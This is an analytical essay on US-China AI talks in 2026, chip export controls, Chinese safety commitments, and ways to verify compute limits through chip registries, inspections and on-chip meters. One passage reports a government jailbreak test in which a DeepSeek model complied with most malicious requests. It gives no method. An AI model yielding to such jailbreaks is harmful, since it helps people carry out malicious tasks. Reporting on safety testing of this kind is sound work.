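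Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two countries to also use the dialogue to share their best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Some accounts of what they agreed on AI are much more official than others.

- The Chinese account says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations generally (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).
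- Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account presents this as his own view and not as a joint commitment.
- Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.
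- The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said both leaders thought it good to have them but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The "minimum guardrails" are therefore at most a shared attitude. During the same visit, VOA reports, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The agreement on military decisions would go further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it has no text that either side could hold the other to. For example, it would not be clear whether an officer approving a list of a hundred targets chosen by a machine counts as human involvement.

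### Did chip controls stop the talks or start them?

Chip controls have not visibly interrupted the talks. BIS issued its rule on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's ministries condemned the rule, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China does suspend talks when it considers a dispute serious enough. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The chip controls may have contributed to the long gap after Geneva, but the change of president in Washington explains much of it.

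It is harder to say whether the controls helped bring China into talks. Bessent's view implies that they did, if they preserved the American lead. Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). Both explanations are self-serving, and they are hard to test because China has never had the lead. The hacking abilities of new models are a more likely cause of the talks. Bessent discussed the talks together with Anthropic's Mythos, while the Treasury was helping the largest American banks fix their software.

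Washington has traded chip controls for minerals and lower tensions, but no official account of the 2026 talks links a chip licence to a safety promise. Such a trade would be easy to arrange, since the same officials negotiate on both subjects. But that overlap also means the AI dialogue could end if the trade truce ends in January.

Friendly summits are weak evidence about enmity as the racing model defines it, which is how bad each side thinks it would be if the other won. Leaders can meet on good terms while their governments plan for the worst. China's drive to replace American chips is probably better evidence, because it suggests that Beijing expects further cutoffs and wants to be able to survive them. Critics of the controls can fairly say that the hostility appeared in industrial policy, where it makes the next restriction less effective without preventing summits.

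### Shared promises and unequal practice

On paper, Chinese and American safety practices have grown more alike since 2023, as the chip controls tightened. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 developers that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to say which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risks below that level. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made similar promises through a Chinese industry alliance, covering safety teams, tests for dangerous behaviour and the security of their systems.

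Chinese institutions have also published safety frameworks. The government's AI safety governance framework, first issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a more technical framework. It sets warning levels and "red lines" for abilities such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, much as American developers' frameworks do.

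Chinese developers' safety practices have lagged behind. In 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that twelve companies had published policies on frontier risks, none of them Chinese. The same year CAISI tested a DeepSeek model with a common jailbreak and found that it complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI is not neutral, since it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, but anyone can repeat the test because DeepSeek publishes its weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did no better in the July 2026 hacking tests.

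China requires developers to pass a security review before they offer a chatbot to the public, and American federal law does not. But the reviewers concentrate on political content, so a model can pass even if it readily helps hackers.

The chip shortage may explain a little of the gap, because safety tests also use computing power and staff. The Entity List may do more direct harm to cooperation. BIS added Zhipu in January 2025, eight months after Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the international commitments. In March BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted Chinese and Western scientists for talks on AI safety a year earlier. A listing does not forbid conversation or published research, but an American laboratory's lawyers may well advise against sharing unpublished test methods with a listed organisation. BIS said the companies and institutes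 it listed were helping China's military modernisation. If that is right, sharing some methods would be a real risk, since a test of hacking ability can also be used to improve that ability.

Governments test models together mostly within the Western alliance. In 2024, Belfield described the network of safety institutes as a group of American allies coordinated through regular summits. Its members have since run joint tests of models and agents in several languages. In February 2025, China set up a counterpart, an association of existing laboratories and institutes, but it is not a member of the network.

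China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference there in July 2026. These countries could gain expertise and a say in the rules, which they mostly lack in the Western network. Their standards might also end up different from the Western network's, so a developer could pass one group's tests and fail the other's.

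The cancelled American Diffusion Rule and China's draft export list both set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to control exports rather than to make models safe, whereas the EU's AI Act applies extra safety duties from 10²⁵. A treaty between rivals would need an independent technical way to check how much computing power developers use. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers to report this themselves, without such a check.

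### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would make access to the best chips depend on such checks. The countries that supply chips would promise not to export them in large numbers to any state until an international agency had found that it complied with the agency's safeguards. A state that failed could try again. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside the international safeguards.

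Two features of the chip industry make such an agreement more plausible. First, the essential suppliers are in only five countries, so few governments need to agree. Many steps in making a chip depend on a single company, whereas each of the nuclear goods under similar controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Second, chips go out of date quickly, so a country cannot stockpile enough of them to ignore the agreement for long.

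Belfield would build it in four stages:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique number, and sellers record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. Auditors follow the chips from owner to owner and make random inspections.
3. New chips include security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Suppliers stop selling large numbers of chips to states that stay outside the safeguards.

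An obvious objection to the agreement is that it would divide the world into countries that are allowed the technology and countries that are not, a criticism also made of the nuclear treaty. Belfield admits that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia could resent it and that China could see it as hostile. He replies that American controls already divide the world, and that his version would at least give excluded countries a way in. He also expected the controls to last because both American parties supported them.

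That expectation has held up only in part. The Trump administration gave up some of its leverage when it cancelled the worldwide limits and offered China the H200, and none of its published conditions for H200 sales required a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities. Beijing then held back most of the chips, so it is doubtful that it would have accepted inspections to get them. Blackwell chips might be more tempting, but Congress was about to ban their sale.

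### How inspectors could check

A treaty could limit the size of training runs, or require governments to report them. Inspectors would then need to know where the large clusters are and what they are running, preferably without seeing anyone's code or data.

It is easier to find computing clusters than to tell what they are running. Infrared images can show a cluster's heat, but not whether it is training AI or simulating the climate. Ansari reports that programs analyzing power use, network traffic and similar signals have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates. But if secret training runs are rare, most of the jobs flagged at that accuracy would be innocent. Suppose a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs in a year, ten of them secret training runs, and the program is right about 95 percent of each kind. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs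 but also flag about 50 innocent jobs, and inspectors would have to investigate all of them.

Random inspections can keep that work manageable. If 1 percent of the chips in a data centre break the rules, an inspector who checks 300 of them will find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = about 95 percent,

whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. The method fails if the owner keeps the offending chips in an undeclared building, which is why Belfield starts with a registry.

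Measuring the training itself would need new hardware. One design that Ansari describes puts 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, which count the chip's work against an allowance. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its owner can reach them through the chip's own software, so a government determined to cheat could probably falsify them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would go further and make chips stop when a run reaches an agreed limit. Such a limit would have to fall over time, because at the current pace of improvement a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

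Of the 20 mechanisms Ansari reviews, those most useful for a treaty are the least developed. He argues that they don't have to be impossible to defeat, provided that tampering leaves traces an inspector could find, as it does with the seals on nuclear material.

In the racing model, teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Checks could therefore do harm by revealing how good a rival's models are. Limiting them to whether the rival has kept to an agreement would avoid this effect. Armstrong and colleagues note that coordination could let teams agree to take more care than they would choose separately, which none of them could safely do if the others might cheat undetected.

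### When China makes its own chips

Chip controls give less leverage as China's own industry grows. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that they already give little, because smuggling, better algorithms and the growing use of smaller models all reduce the value of controlling the best chips. It recommends controlling several things at once, including large-scale use of models and access through the cloud, jointly with allies. The claim that chip controls already give little leverage is too strong yet. Huawei still produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and better algorithms also help those with more chips. But Chatham House is probably right that no single control will last.

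Timing is a serious problem for verification. Ansari cites estimates that meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If companies had begun in 2026, the meters would be in common use between about 2032 and 2034. If China meets its own targets for EUV lithography, which AI Futures Project doubts, American suppliers will lose much of their leverage before the meters are ready. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese-made chips already provide about half the computing power inside China, though many contain parts that TSMC made.

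Washington could not require meters in chips designed by Huawei and made by SMIC. China would have to install them itself, and would presumably want the same in Nvidia's chips. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such an agreement in the early 1970s, when they agreed to limit the missiles each built. They checked compliance by satellite because Moscow would not accept inspectors. Satellite images can show data centres but not what happens inside them, so the United States and China would have to allow more intrusive checks.

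An agreement between two self-sufficient powers would also need different terms, because access to American chips would be worth little to China by then. China would most likely want the United States to limit its training runs in return for a limit on China's own, which would require Washington to accept the brakes that Trump has ruled out.
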